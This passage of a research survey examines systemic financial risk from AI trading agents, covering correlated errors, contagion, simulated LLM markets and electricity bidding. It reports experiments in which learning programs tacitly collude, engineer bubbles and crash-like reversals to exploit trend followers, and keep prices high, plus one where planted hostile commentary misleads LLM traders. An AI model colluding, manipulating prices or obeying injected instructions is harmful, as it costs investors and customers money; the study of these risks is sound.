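| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.25 |
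|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 10 | $1.26 | $1.32 | $2.28 |
| 100 | $0.40 | $0.56 | $2.03 |
| 10,000 | $0.04 | $0.40 | $2.00 |

A correlation of 0.01 between the errors of any two agents would be very hard to notice, yet among 10,000 agents it makes the average error about ten times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. This matters in a market because prices respond chiefly to the net total of all orders.

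Agents can act alike without sharing an error. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's action into a corrective part, proportional to the gap between the true value and the current price, and a residual, which covers everything else, such as reactions to recent trends or to the tone of the news. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, every agent should buy, so it is not an error when they all do. Only the residuals enter ρ and σ².

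Ross and colleagues suggest that more capable models may pick out the same features of their data, which raises the correlation ρ, while better reasoning may lower the variance σ². The floor is the product of ρ and σ², so it rises only if ρ grows by a larger factor than σ² falls. For example, if σ² halves, the floor drops by a sixth when ρ goes from 0.3 to 0.5, but rises by a sixth when ρ goes from 0.3 to 0.7. Among the language models Ross and colleagues tested, the floor was about half of a single model's variance.

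Mixing models from different companies removes only part of the correlation. Agents from one model family share habits from its design and training, but agents from different families may also share circumstances. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, the main shared circumstance was a similar starting portfolio, so agents reached their limits on cash or shares at similar moments, whichever model they used.

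### The argument against monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021, as Ross and colleagues recount, that sharing one algorithm can leave society worse off even if that algorithm is better for each user than the alternatives. Such a monoculture is still attractive because everyone can use the most accurate model.

In a simple example, three market makers quote prices for a share, and trading continues as long as at least one of them does. If all three use the same model, and it fails on one day in 100, trading stops on one day in 100. If each uses a separate, less reliable model that fails independently on one day in 50, trading stops only when all three fail on the same day, which happens on one day in 125,000.

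The shared model still causes half as many individual failures, so it would be the better choice if harm were proportional to the number of market makers that stop. The case against monoculture therefore depends on harm growing faster than the number of failures. It does here, because trading can continue when two market makers stop but not when three do.

### Several providers

In practice, agents run on models from several companies. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) extended the theory to this case for AI agents that manage clients' investments. Personalisation, h, is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own context. The rest comes from the models, and ρx is the fraction of that remainder that all providers' models have in common. Provider concentration, H, is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, which equals the probability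 that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider.

The views of two clients with the same provider have a correlation of 1 − h. For two clients with different providers, it is (1 − h)ρx. The average over all pairs is therefore

ρ = (1 − h) × [H + (1 − H)ρx] = (1 − h)C, where C = ρx + (1 − ρx)H

The effective number of independent decision-makers is the number of unrelated agents whose average view would vary just as much. Unrelated agents have an average with variance σ²/N, so setting σ²/N_eff equal to the variance formula above gives

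N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, this tends to 1/ρ, or 1/[(1 − h)C].

Kohli uses h = 0.4 and ρx = 0.48. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H = 0.66. Then C = 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66 = 0.823, and the effective number is 1 / (0.6 × 0.823), or about 2.0. Millions of agents would vary in their views about as much as two independent investors. Among businesses that buy access to models directly, H is about 0.28, so the effective number is about 2.7. Even with countless tiny providers (H = 0), it would be only 3.5, because the models would still share the correlation ρx.

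A simulation with 1,500 agents gave 1.98 where the formula predicted 2.01. This confirms the algebra but not the inputs. H comes from usage data and ρx from the experiment by Ross and colleagues, but h = 0.4 is an assumption, and Kohli tries values from 0.2 to 0.9 elsewhere in the paper. The answer depends heavily on it:

| Personalisation | H = 0.66 | H = 0.28 | H = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
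| h = 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| h = 0.9 | 12.1 | 16.0 | 20.8 |

Raising h from 0.4 to 0.9 multiplies the effective number by six, while removing all provider concentration multiplies it by only 1.7. Personalisation counts here only if it changes what an agent expects of the market. Tailoring a plan to a client's age does not add an independent view if every agent still has the same opinion of each share.

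### Common exposure

A correlation averages over calm and bad periods. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, focus on the bad ones. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. In their model, many agents run on the same foundation model, a general-purpose model on which developers build applications. Each agent causes some ordinary harm independently of the others, and occasionally a common shock, such as a faulty update, hits them all. They measure expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst periods, here the worst 5%.

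In their illustration, ordinary harm averages 0.15 per agent, and in 3% of periods a common shock adds 1, so the overall average is 0.18. With thousands of agents, ordinary harm comes to about 0.15 each in every period. But the shocks fill three of the worst five percentage points, so the expected shortfall is 0.15 + 3/5 × 1 = 0.75. In general it approaches

μ + M × p / (1 − τ)

where μ is average ordinary harm, M the size of the shock, p its probability and 1 − τ the share of periods that count as the worst. More agents do not lower this floor. Without the common shock, expected shortfall would fall to 0.15.

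In this example, the harms of two agents have a correlation of about 0.56 over all periods, given the distribution of ordinary harm that Nagaraj and Lee use in their simulation. In the 97% of periods without a shock, the correlation is zero, so a supervisor who measured it only then would wrongly conclude that the agents were independent.

### Contagion and deference

A fault can also pass from one agent to another, for example through shared passwords or tools. If each agent has c connections on average and a fault crosses each with probability q, then β = cq plays the part of a propagation ratio. Nagaraj and Lee place the connections at random. In a very large population, an outbreak that starts with one agent then stays small if β is below 1, the percolation threshold. Above 1, it can reach a share S of all agents, where

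S = 1 − e^(−βS)

This gives S = 31% at β = 1.2 and 80% at β = 2. Many outbreaks still die out early, because S is also the probability that a random starting agent sets off a large one. Dividing the agents into m sealed groups limits the damage from one starting point to S/m, but an attacker can avoid this limit by starting in every group. Using different models lowers q, since an attack that works on one may fail on another.

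Faults can also spread through the messages agents exchange, because a compromised agent can persuade others to take a harmful action. If technical connections contribute 0.8 to β and persuasion contributes 0.4, neither would cause a large outbreak alone, but their sum of 1.2 would. Adding them is correct only if persuaded agents also spread the technical fault. If they can pass on only the persuasive message, the larger value determines whether the outbreak grows, and at 0.8 it stays small. An operator who has checked only passwords and tools would not know which case applied.

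Agents may also follow one another's behaviour without any fault to pass on. Nagaraj and Lee represent this by adding to each agent's harm a fraction λ of its peers' average. Taking the average over all agents gives

average harm = (common shock + average ordinary harm) / (1 − λ)

At λ = 0.6, deference multiplies everything by 2.5, so the floor rises from 0.75 to 1.875. Without a common shock, a constant λ raises average harm but leaves no collective risk in a large population, because the independent harms have already averaged out.

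The result changes if agents defer more in bad times. In another example, every agent runs a different model and no shock hits them directly, but λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in 3% of periods. Average harm in those periods rises from 0.17 to 0.375, and expected shortfall is 0.29, compared with an overall average harm of 0.17. This creates a risk floor even though the agents share no model. Separating the agents into groups would help only if the groups had their bad periods at different times, which is unlikely when a whole market is in turmoil. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in deference under stress a conjecture and know of no experiment that has tested it.

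### Harm that nobody can undo

For irreversible harm, such as a huge payment that no one can recall, Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention in advance lowers the floor. A fraction g of agents is exposed to the common shock. During a shock, an exposed agent takes the irreversible action with probability φ, and at all other times with a lower probability φ₀, which also applies to unexposed agents. With θ for the harm done by each action and c now for the strength of prevention, from 0 to 1, the floor is

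θ × [φ₀ + g × (φ − φ₀) × (1 − c) × p / (1 − τ)]

With θ = 1, φ = 0.5, φ₀ = 0.01 and the same shocks as before, the floor is 0.304 if every agent is exposed (g = 1) and there is no prevention (c = 0). Halving g or raising c to 0.5 lowers it to 0.157. An operator can reduce g by moving some agents to a different model, and can raise c by removing the agents' permission to make such payments. The formula includes neither the number of agents nor any control that finds the harm afterwards.

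The formula omits later checks on the assumption that they come too late. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review can sometimes stop an irreversible action, it partly replaces prevention. They describe their conclusion as a claim about how a system's controls are arranged, one that operators have to defend case by case. They also count mandatory human approval before an action as prevention. The practical advice is therefore to put checks before the action, which is sound but less surprising than a theorem that monitoring cannot work would be.

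The argument has two other limits in markets. It applies better to irrevocable transfers and very large trades than to ordinary financial losses, which a later payment can in principle compensate for. Also, g is no longer fixed once agents can persuade one another, because exposed agents can draw in others. Restricting which agents may message which others then becomes another way to lower the floor.

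Nagaraj and Lee chose all the figures in these examples to illustrate the structure of the theory, and they regard estimating the real values as the main unsolved problem. A company may have seen only one failure across all its agents, or none, which is too little data to estimate p well. Common shocks, contagion and imitation also look much alike in aggregate records, so telling them apart would take experiments, such as changing which agents can communicate and comparing the results.

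### The advantage of selling early

Agents can crash a market without making any errors. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a global game, a model in which each investor receives a slightly different signal about the state of the market and must guess what the others will do. Selling becomes more attractive as more investors sell, which economists call strategic complementarity. They conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe by adding speed, common data and better information processing to the existing weaknesses of borrowing, liquidity shortages and opacity.

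A textbook game, simpler than theirs, shows the logic. A market crashes if the share of investors who sell exceeds its strength s, a number between 0 and 1. Holding earns a gain G if the market survives and a loss L if it crashes, while selling earns nothing. Each investor knows s almost exactly. Investors who are just undecided cannot tell whether their own signal is higher or lower than most, so they regard every possible share of sellers as equally likely, and put the chance of a crash at 1 − s. They are indifferent when (1 − s) × L = s × G. The market therefore crashes whenever

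s < L / (G + L)

If the possible gain and loss from holding are equal, any market with a strength below 0.5 crashes. A market with a strength of 0.49 crashes even though it could have survived sales by 49% of investors. If fast programs sell first, and anyone who is late loses four times the possible gain, the limit rises to 0.8, so markets with strengths between 0.5 and 0.8 now crash too. Every investor has read the signal correctly, so a more accurate model would not prevent these crashes.

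Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI may absorb small shocks and amplify large ones. AI could therefore look safe in ordinary times, and a long quiet period would be poor evidence of stability. They argue for a direction of change but do not estimate the probability of a crisis. Their argument also depends on investors gaining by leaving early, and a fund with no debt and no clients who can withdraw their money has less reason to do so.

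### From shared errors to a crash

Correlated errors produce a common shock, but a cascade also needs feedback. When the 10,000 agents each misread one report in a thousand, independent errors moved the price by about 0.02% on a typical report. Shared errors moved it by 0.63%, but only on one report in a thousand. Averaged over all reports, the shared errors moved the price about 30 times less, because price impact grows only with the square root of order size. Shared errors are more dangerous only if a 0.63% move sets off further selling that a 0.02% move would not.

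Kohli's formula for large losses separates the initial price fall from the automatic selling that follows, which multiplies that fall by 1 / (1 − f), with f as in the fire-sale model. The correlation ρ between agents' trades affects only the initial fall, and weakly. The typical size of the agents' combined orders grows with √ρ, and price impact grows with the square root of that size, so the initial fall grows with the fourth root of ρ. Doubling ρ makes the loss 19% larger, whereas raising f from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles it. Kohli adds that f falls as selling mounts, because each further order moves the price less, but rises with market volatility.

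This formula uses the correlation between trades, which can differ from the correlation between views. Agents that share a poor opinion of one company may sell its shares and buy another's, leaving the overall market almost unchanged. In Kohli's simulations, spreading clients over more providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but making their automatic risk rules less alike did. This limits how far Nagaraj and Lee's advice applies, because prevention aimed only at the choice of model would not have addressed the source of the feedback.

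Agreement can also steady a market. In the framework of Ross and colleagues, the price changes in each round by the agents' average action. If w is the average strength of their corrective response, then

new gap = (1 − w) × old gap − average residual

where the gap is the true value minus the price. At w = 0.5 and with no residual, a gap of $20 shrinks to $10 and then to $5. If the residuals are independent from one round to the next, the variance of the gap settles at the variance of the average residual divided by w(2 − w). That is 1.3 times the residual variance at w = 0.5 and 5.3 times at w = 0.1, so the same risk floor does about four times as much damage where agents respond weakly to accurate information.

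Responding too strongly is also harmful. At w = 2.5, a share that is $20 too cheap becomes $30 too expensive in the next round and $45 too cheap in the one after, even though every agent knows its true value. The agents in Ross and colleagues' simulated markets did not overreact this way. The price stayed closer to the true value as more agents took part, until the researchers gave them all the same false commentary.

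## Experiments with AI traders in simulated markets

The theory leaves open how similar AI traders' errors are and how much further trading each trade causes. Market records can't yet settle either question because researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, as Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. Researchers therefore run AI traders in simulated markets instead.

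### How alike language models trade

In their first experiment, Ross and colleagues described 64 trading situations to seven language models without simulating a market. The situations varied in the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the opinions of analysts. Each model answered every situation five times, and the researchers averaged the five orders. For each model, they fitted a straight line relating its orders to the price gap, then kept the residual, which is the part of each order that the line did not explain. If a model usually buys ten shares when a share is $20 too cheap, but buys 14 after a rising trend, the residual is four shares.

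Among the 21 possible pairs of seven models, those with higher average scores on general tests of ability had more strongly correlated residuals. Ability and an indicator for pairs from the same company together explained 48% of the variation between pairs when the researchers measured ability by users' votes, and 58% when they used an exam called MMLU-Pro. Sharing a company made no detectable difference. The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021, and averaging over more models could not bring it below 0.010. Kohli's risk floor of about one half comes from this ratio.

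The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model belongs to six of them and one unusual model shifts all six. The two measures of ability also differ sharply for some models. Among the eight models in the paper's appendix, GPT-5.4 nano ranks third by votes and second to last on the exam. Most of the eight are small, cheap models, and none was among the strongest models of late 2026.

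A more basic problem is that the straight-line fit removed only the models' response to the price gap. If two capable models both interpret the analysts' opinions sensibly, their similar responses stay in the residuals and make them correlate, while a weak model's erratic answers will not correlate with any other model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence that capable models act alike than that they make the same mistakes.

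Language models share some trading behavior with each other and with people. In the simulated auctions of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), LLM traders expected recent price moves to continue, and the researchers could change the size of the resulting bubbles by rewording the prompts. As in classic experiments with human traders, more disagreement went with more trading, and an excess of bids over offers predicted a price rise. Human investors often don't trade on the beliefs they report, but these agents traded on theirs. According to Kohli, Chen and others found in 2024 that language models' forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts. Traders who buy because the price has just risen add to the feedback between prices and orders.

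Hansen and Lee (2025) reported a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They tested language models in classic laboratory experiments on herding, in which each trader has a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied mainly on the private clue and followed the crowd less than people do. Explicit instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd when herding was profitable.

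This result is consistent with that of Ross and colleagues because the two experiments measured different things. Herding means following other traders against one's own information. Agents that don't herd are less likely to pass on a cascade, since one agent's sale does not persuade the next to sell, but a common shock can still affect them all. In a herding experiment, the clues differ from trader to trader by design, whereas a thousand agents that read the same news service effectively share one clue.

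### A shared signal, true and false

Ross and colleagues then built a market for a single stock and ran it for 100 rounds. The stock's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Each LLM agent saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of that value, along with recent prices and its own cash and holdings, and chose how many shares to buy or sell. The other participants were noise traders, who bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the average net order. The researchers raised the percentage of LLM agents step by step, using one model family at a time and five runs for each setting.

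The more LLM agents took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With no noise traders left, the results were:

| Model | Shares ordered per dollar of mispricing | Average distance of price from value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The model with the highest scores on general tests left the largest error uncorrected, because it traded most cautiously. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but their order fits the theory that weaker corrections leave more of the error in place. The agents also had an easy task, because the market showed them the approximate right answer in every round. In a real market, finding that answer is most of the work.

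In the last experiment, the researchers added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's instructions in every round. In one version the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and the price still tracked the value better than with noise traders alone. In the hostile version, all eight claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. An agent that obeyed would treat a share worth $120 as worth between $92 and $96. The proportion of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with the generic comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet with the hostile ones.

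When all the traders were LLM agents, the average distance between price and value rose to five to seven times the baseline. In their discussion, Ross and colleagues identify this baseline as the market of noise traders alone, which seems inconsistent with the set-up. A price that started at $100 and never moved would differ from value by about $10 on average. Five to seven times that is $50 to $70, far more than if the traders had followed the commentary completely. The multiple makes more sense if the comparison is with generic commentary, which the paper also calls a baseline. The distance clearly increased relative to either baseline, though there were only three runs per setting.

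It is less clear how far the result applies to real misinformation. The comments included an instruction, so the experiment partly tested whether the models follow instructions, and Sonnet, the most capable of the three, was misled the most. The experiment also didn't compare the models with human traders, who might have believed eight unanimous warnings too. None of these markets mixed model families, so the researchers could only predict that a mixture would fail in the same way, because every family would read the same comments.

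The false commentary was a severe common shock, but little in this market could turn it into a cascade. The agents had no debts and no automatic instructions to sell after a loss. As the price fell, it approached the value they had been told to expect, so they had less reason to keep selling. Volatility still rose with the share of LLM agents, even under generic commentary.

### Advice for millions of clients

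Kohli's simulation includes the automatic selling that Ross and colleagues left out. In it, AI agents manage the savings of many clients and trade 20 large American shares. The shares' underlying returns come from 8,312 days of real prices between 1990 and 2022, which the program cuts into blocks of about 20 days and shuffles. In the baseline case, the agents manage 5% of the market.

The agents follow written rules and contain no language model. Each has a view of every share, partly shared with other agents and partly specific to its client, and acts on a new view only after a conversation with the client. The chance of a conversation is 10% the day after prices stay the same, 25% after an average move and 55% after a move three times as large, because people check their savings when markets are in the news.

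A risk check also runs every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which cuts the client's shareholdings when markets become too volatile. For a client who normally keeps 60% of the portfolio in shares, the target is 12% a year. If forecast volatility rises to 16%, the rule multiplies the shareholding by 12/16, which reduces it to 45% of the portfolio. Thirty percent of agents have a loss limit, which halves the holdings once the portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.

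Prices respond to these trades through an imbalance F, the agents' net orders that the rest of the market has not yet absorbed, measured in days of normal trading volume. Each day

F = 0.95 × yesterday's F + today's net orders

and the agents' trading moves the price away from its underlying path by

σ × √F

in the direction of the imbalance, where σ is the current estimate of daily volatility. Suppose the agents sell one in every hundred of the shares they manage. Because they hold 5% of the market, this comes to about an eighth of a normal day's trading. At a volatility of 1.5%, the price drops by 0.53%, and a day later it is still 0.52% below its path. If volatility has doubled in the meantime, the same imbalance depresses the price by 1.04%. The loop closes here, because the additional fall raises the volatility estimate, which is what the volatility targets respond to.

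Kohli measured tail loss, meaning a five-day fall so large that the agents' own trading causes a bigger one only 1% of the time. It was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Doubling the agents' share raised the loss by roughly 40%, about what a square-root law predicts. Agents that checked and traded daily caused 1.5 to 1.9 times the tail loss of an older type of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. That ratio is imprecise, at 1.82 plus or minus 0.79 for a 5% share.

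Ordinary statistics showed hardly any of this. The whole market's annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when agents managed 15% of the market.

Kohli also replayed seven historical crises with agents added. At a 10% share, they deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of 39.7%, by 8.6 percentage points. They made the 2008 low 1.5 points shallower because they sold early in the long decline and had begun to buy back before it ended. The agents were most dangerous in fast crashes. The replays are limited because the historical investors cannot respond to the agents' selling, and their recorded trades already include any selling that similar rules caused at the time.

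### Different models or different rules

The standard remedy for monoculture is to limit dependence on any one model. Kohli tested it by spreading clients evenly over ten providers, and compared the result with several other changes. In each comparison the underlying returns, clients and views were identical, so any difference came from the change itself:

| Change | Effect on tail loss | 95% margin |
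|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% | ±5 |
| Much more personalised views | +6% | ±3 |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% | ±6 |
| Risk rules that differ between agents | −52% | ±6 |
| Cap on agents' combined trading | −35% | ±4 |
| Spread trades, varied rules and cap together | −63% | ±4 |

The cap, which Kohli calls a participation breaker, limits the agents to 10% of a day's normal volume once their combined orders exceed 20%. It was active on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures, because the agents then seldom all traded at once. The three measures together caused clients no measurable loss and worked about as well under 14 alternative assumptions, lowering tail loss by 59 to 70%.

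Using agents from different providers did not help, because agents that share views mostly move money from one stock to another. The whole market falls only when all the agents cut their holdings together, which the risk rules cause them to do.

Concentration even seemed to help slightly. When agents acted strongly on their views, tail loss was 2.05% if the views were independent and 1.44% if all agents used a single provider. This comes from the square root in the price formula. Suppose switching between two shares has left a buying imbalance of 9 units in one and a selling imbalance of 9 in the other, so that one price is 3 above its path and the other 3 below. If the agents then sell 7 units of each, the imbalances become +2 and −16, and the prices move to 1.4 above and 4 below their paths, an average fall of 1.3. Without the earlier switching, the same sales would lower both prices by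 2.6. When Kohli made price impact proportional to order size instead, the benefit was no longer distinguishable from zero, but there was still no sign of harm.

Having several providers limited the damage when one provider's model failed. Kohli gave the agents of a single provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, by 0.67% when it served 40%, and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When every provider received the same false view, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of the number of providers. Limiting dependence on one model therefore protects well against a fault in that model but does little against bad information that all models read. Kohli also recommends it against crowding in individual shares, but the figures barely support this. Moving to ten equal providers changed the size of sudden moves between shares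 by only 1 to 5%, while the three automation measures together reduced it by 24% in the baseline case.

The best of those measures depended on the rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the targets cut tail loss by 65% and slower trading cut it by 19%. When every agent had a loss limit, slower trading cut tail loss by 34% and varying the limits had no clear effect. Volatility targets respond mostly to turbulence in the market as a whole, which an agent cannot reduce by trading slowly. Loss limits cause large, abrupt sales, and spreading those sales out makes them less likely to push other clients past their own limits.

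Even in a harsher version of Kohli's market, with proportional price impact and a risk rule for every agent, feedback from each fall caused a further fall estimated to be at most 6% as large. Kohli also tried to forecast tail losses in 240 randomly varied markets, using an index built from the size of the agents' combined orders, market volatility and price impact. The index explained 56% of the variation, and including the feedback did not improve it. Most of the damage therefore looks like a common shock, in which thousands of identical rules respond to the same rise in volatility, with only a weak cascade added. However, the feedback estimate is an average over all days and could be too low for the worst ones.

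The conclusion about providers also depends on how Kohli built the agents. A provider's model affects only an agent's view of each share, while the risk rules are set outside the model and are the same for every provider. If a language model also determined when to cut a client's holdings, choosing a provider would also mean choosing a risk rule, and spreading clients over several providers might vary the rules as well. Ross and colleagues' results suggest that the rules would vary less than one might hope.

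Kohli is one independent researcher who used the AI model Claude to help develop the simulation and draft the paper. The code and results are public, so others can check them. The finding that similar selling rules are dangerous agrees with older experience, notably the formula-driven selling of October 1987. But the 63% figure is specific to this model, in which human traders never buy from the agents at bargain prices or sell ahead of them.

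### Programs that learn to move a price together

So far, AI traders have caused trouble by accident. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied traders that learn to profit from a less efficient market. Their simulated speculators receive information about a share's value and use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated profit, Q, for every action in every state of the market. After each trade it updates the entry:

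new Q = (1 − a) × old Q + a × (profit now + γ × best Q in the next state)

Here a is the weight of new experience and γ is the weight of future profits. Early in training the program often tries actions at random, and later it mostly picks the action with the highest Q.

A small example shows why informed traders might hold back. Two speculators know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every thousand shares they buy raise the price by $1. If each maximizes its own profit given what the other buys, both buy 3,333 shares and earn about $11,100, and the price ends $3.33 below the true value. If both buy only 2,500, each earns $12,500 and the price ends $5 below the true value. But one of them could then buy 3,750 and earn about $14,100 in that round, at the other's expense. Restraint lasts only if buying more reduces that speculator's later profits, for example because the other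 returns to aggressive trading.

The programs learned to avoid trading aggressively without exchanging messages, an instance of tacit collusion. In Goldstein's account, how they learned this depended on the amount of random trading. When there was little, an unusually large price move revealed that someone had traded aggressively, and the other programs responded by doing the same. Each program therefore learned that aggressive trading would not be profitable. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could not detect aggressive trading from price moves, but their profits were still above the competitive level. With an intermediate amount, profits did not exceed that level.

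Goldstein calls the result in very noisy markets "artificial stupidity". Suppose aggressive buying has a Q of 100, cautious buying has a Q of 80, and a is 0.1. An aggressive purchase then loses 200 through bad luck. Leaving future profits aside, the new Q for aggressive buying is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, so the program switches to cautious buying. If it has nearly stopped experimenting by then, it may never try aggressive buying enough to correct the low Q. A cautious buyer loses less through bad luck, so the opposite error is rarer, and all the programs end up too cautious.

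In both cases the price carries less information and the market is less liquid, so it is more exposed to a large order. But the traders do not cause crashes in these experiments. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises a second paper, in which the same three economists looked for crashes caused by more advanced programs. These programs have a planning module that estimates how a trade now will change the market they face later. They share the market with trend followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and with arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited capital.

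When good news arrives, the speculators buy together and push the price above the asset's new value. The rise attracts the trend followers, whose buying pushes it higher. The speculators then sell to them, causing what Goldstein calls a "crash-like reversal". The same method also works in reverse, creating an artificial slump instead of a bubble.

Dou and colleagues expected such a plan to be hard to sustain for two reasons. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, and if one spoils the plan before a large bubble has formed, the others can do little to punish it. The programs overcame both difficulties by learning rules that respond to the whole path of the price, and they settled on these strategies when trend following was strong.

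This experiment comes closest of those here to a true cascade. The trend followers respond to the price and to one another's purchases, and the speculators have learned to start that process and profit from it. More accurate models would not remove the danger, as in the game of selling early, but weaker trend following would. The language models in *Dissecting AI Trading* extrapolated recent prices, which is worrying because AI agents that advise ordinary savers could become the trend followers that other AI agents exploit. This is a conjecture, since neither experiment put both types of program in one market.

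It is also uncertain how well the result would carry over to a market with many speculators. The simulated market has few, which makes coordination easier, and its trend followers keep trading after every loss.

### The limits of a simulated market

Goldstein argues that experiments on AI traders avoid a common objection to experiments on people, who may behave differently in a laboratory than with their own money. He writes that a trading algorithm does not distinguish between an experiment and a real market, so the results are "quite credible" for real ones.

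This argument is partly right, because a Q-learning program does not change its behaviour to impress an experimenter, and a researcher can run exactly the program that a firm would use. But the strategy a program learns depends on the market in which it learns. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, changing only the amount of random trading took the programs from collusion to competition and back again. A researcher who misjudged that amount would predict the wrong behaviour even with the right algorithm. The argument is weaker still for language models, because they receive a written description of their situation and respond strongly to its wording, as the false commentary showed.

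Simulated markets remove the main fault of recorded prices, which is that a trader's own orders cannot move them. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) pointed out that a program trained on past data will therefore never learn that manipulation is profitable. Dou and colleagues could not have found their bubbles without a simulation.

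A simulated market is itself a bounded environment, because its designer decides who takes part and how they may respond. Ross and colleagues fixed the effect of an order on the price. Kohli represented every investor other than the AI agents with a formula. In a real market, funds would notice a crowd of predictable sellers and either buy cheaply from them, which would soften the fall, or sell first, which would deepen it. Kohli's simulation can't show which would happen because it includes neither response. Project Logos, in which central banks simulate a market with LLM traders, faces the same problem.

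Researchers usually defend a simulation by comparing it with real data. Kohli's simulated market reproduces several features of real share prices, including their volatility, the frequency of extreme days and the tendency of shares to fall together in a crisis. But it does so almost equally well with no AI agents as with agents managing 15% of the market. The comparison therefore supports the part of the model that came from historical prices, but provides hardly any evidence about the agents. Testing how the model represents agents would require records of what real ones bought and sold during a sharp fall. As Kohli notes, agents do not yet trade on a scale that would produce such records.

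## AI bidders in electricity markets

Electricity markets offer more real-world evidence than share markets, because software already submits most of the bids in Australia's main electricity market. Unlike share markets, they also depend on power lines with limited capacity, which restricts which customers each generator can compete for.

### How the market sets prices

A generator bids by telling the grid operator how much power it can produce and the lowest price it will accept. The operator uses the bids and expected demand to work out the dispatch, meaning how much each generator should produce. It looks for the cheapest dispatch that supplies every location without overloading a line, often using the same linear power-flow equations that Hines and colleagues used to simulate blackouts. In many markets, each location, or node, has its own price, equal to the cost of supplying one more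 megawatt there. Every generator at the node receives that price, even if it bid less.

Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW) joins two nodes, West and East. Customers use 100 MW in West and 200 MW in East. In West, generator A can produce 150 MW at a cost of €20 per megawatt-hour, and B can produce 120 MW at €30. In East, C can produce 120 MW at €50. A and C bid their costs, and B either does the same or asks for €80:

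| | B bids €30 | B bids €80 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Output of B | 50 MW | 30 MW |
| Output of C | 100 MW | 120 MW |
| Flow from West to East | 100 MW (line full) | 80 MW |
| Price in West | €30 | €80 |
| Price in East | €50 | €80 |

When B bids €30, the line is full, so one more megawatt in East has to come from C at €50. When B bids €80, the operator replaces as much of B's output as it can with power from C. The line then has spare capacity, and one more megawatt anywhere would come from B, so A and C also receive €80, although neither changed its bid. B sells less but earns €1,500 an hour above its costs, up from zero, and customers pay €11,000 an hour more.

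B can do this alone because A and C together can supply only 270 of the 300 MW. If B were instead two 60 MW plants with separate owners, and only one owner bid €80, the other would supply the 50 MW and the price in West would stay at €30. If both bid €80, the price would be €80 again, and each would earn €750 an hour from half of the sales. But either could then bid €79, sell all 30 MW and earn €1,470 an hour. As with the simulated speculators of Dou and colleagues, this tacit collusion would last only if undercutting the other owner led to lower profits later, here because the other owner would go back to bidding €30.

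### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave the first clear demonstration that pricing programs can learn collusive strategies by themselves. In their basic experiment, two Q-learning programs sold competing products. Each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices of the previous round. The researchers measured collusion by

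profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under competition and 1 if the programs earn as much as a monopolist would. Across all the learning settings they tried, it was between 0.7 and 0.9. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with cuts of its own, and prices then climbed back gradually. Collusion weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial.

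Programs that learn badly can also charge too much, so Calvano and colleagues tested whether the high prices came from collusion. They reduced the weight that the programs gave to future profits, which removes the incentive to avoid punishment. The profit gain fell from over 0.8 to 0.16. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish rivals, also earned only slightly more than competitive profits.

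Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for the same behaviour in a simulated electricity market with seven nodes and four learning generators, each able to produce 35 to 42 MW. Customers used a fixed amount of power whatever the price. In each round, a generator's program chose a single number β, which set its bids by the rule

bid = true cost + β × (share of capacity in use)

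For example, with a cost of €20 and β = 40, a generator asks about €22 for the first twelfth of its capacity and €58 for the last. Each program received its own output and profit and the price at every node, but not the other programs' bids. The programs trained for 100,000 rounds with a reinforcement-learning method that uses neural networks instead of a Q-table.

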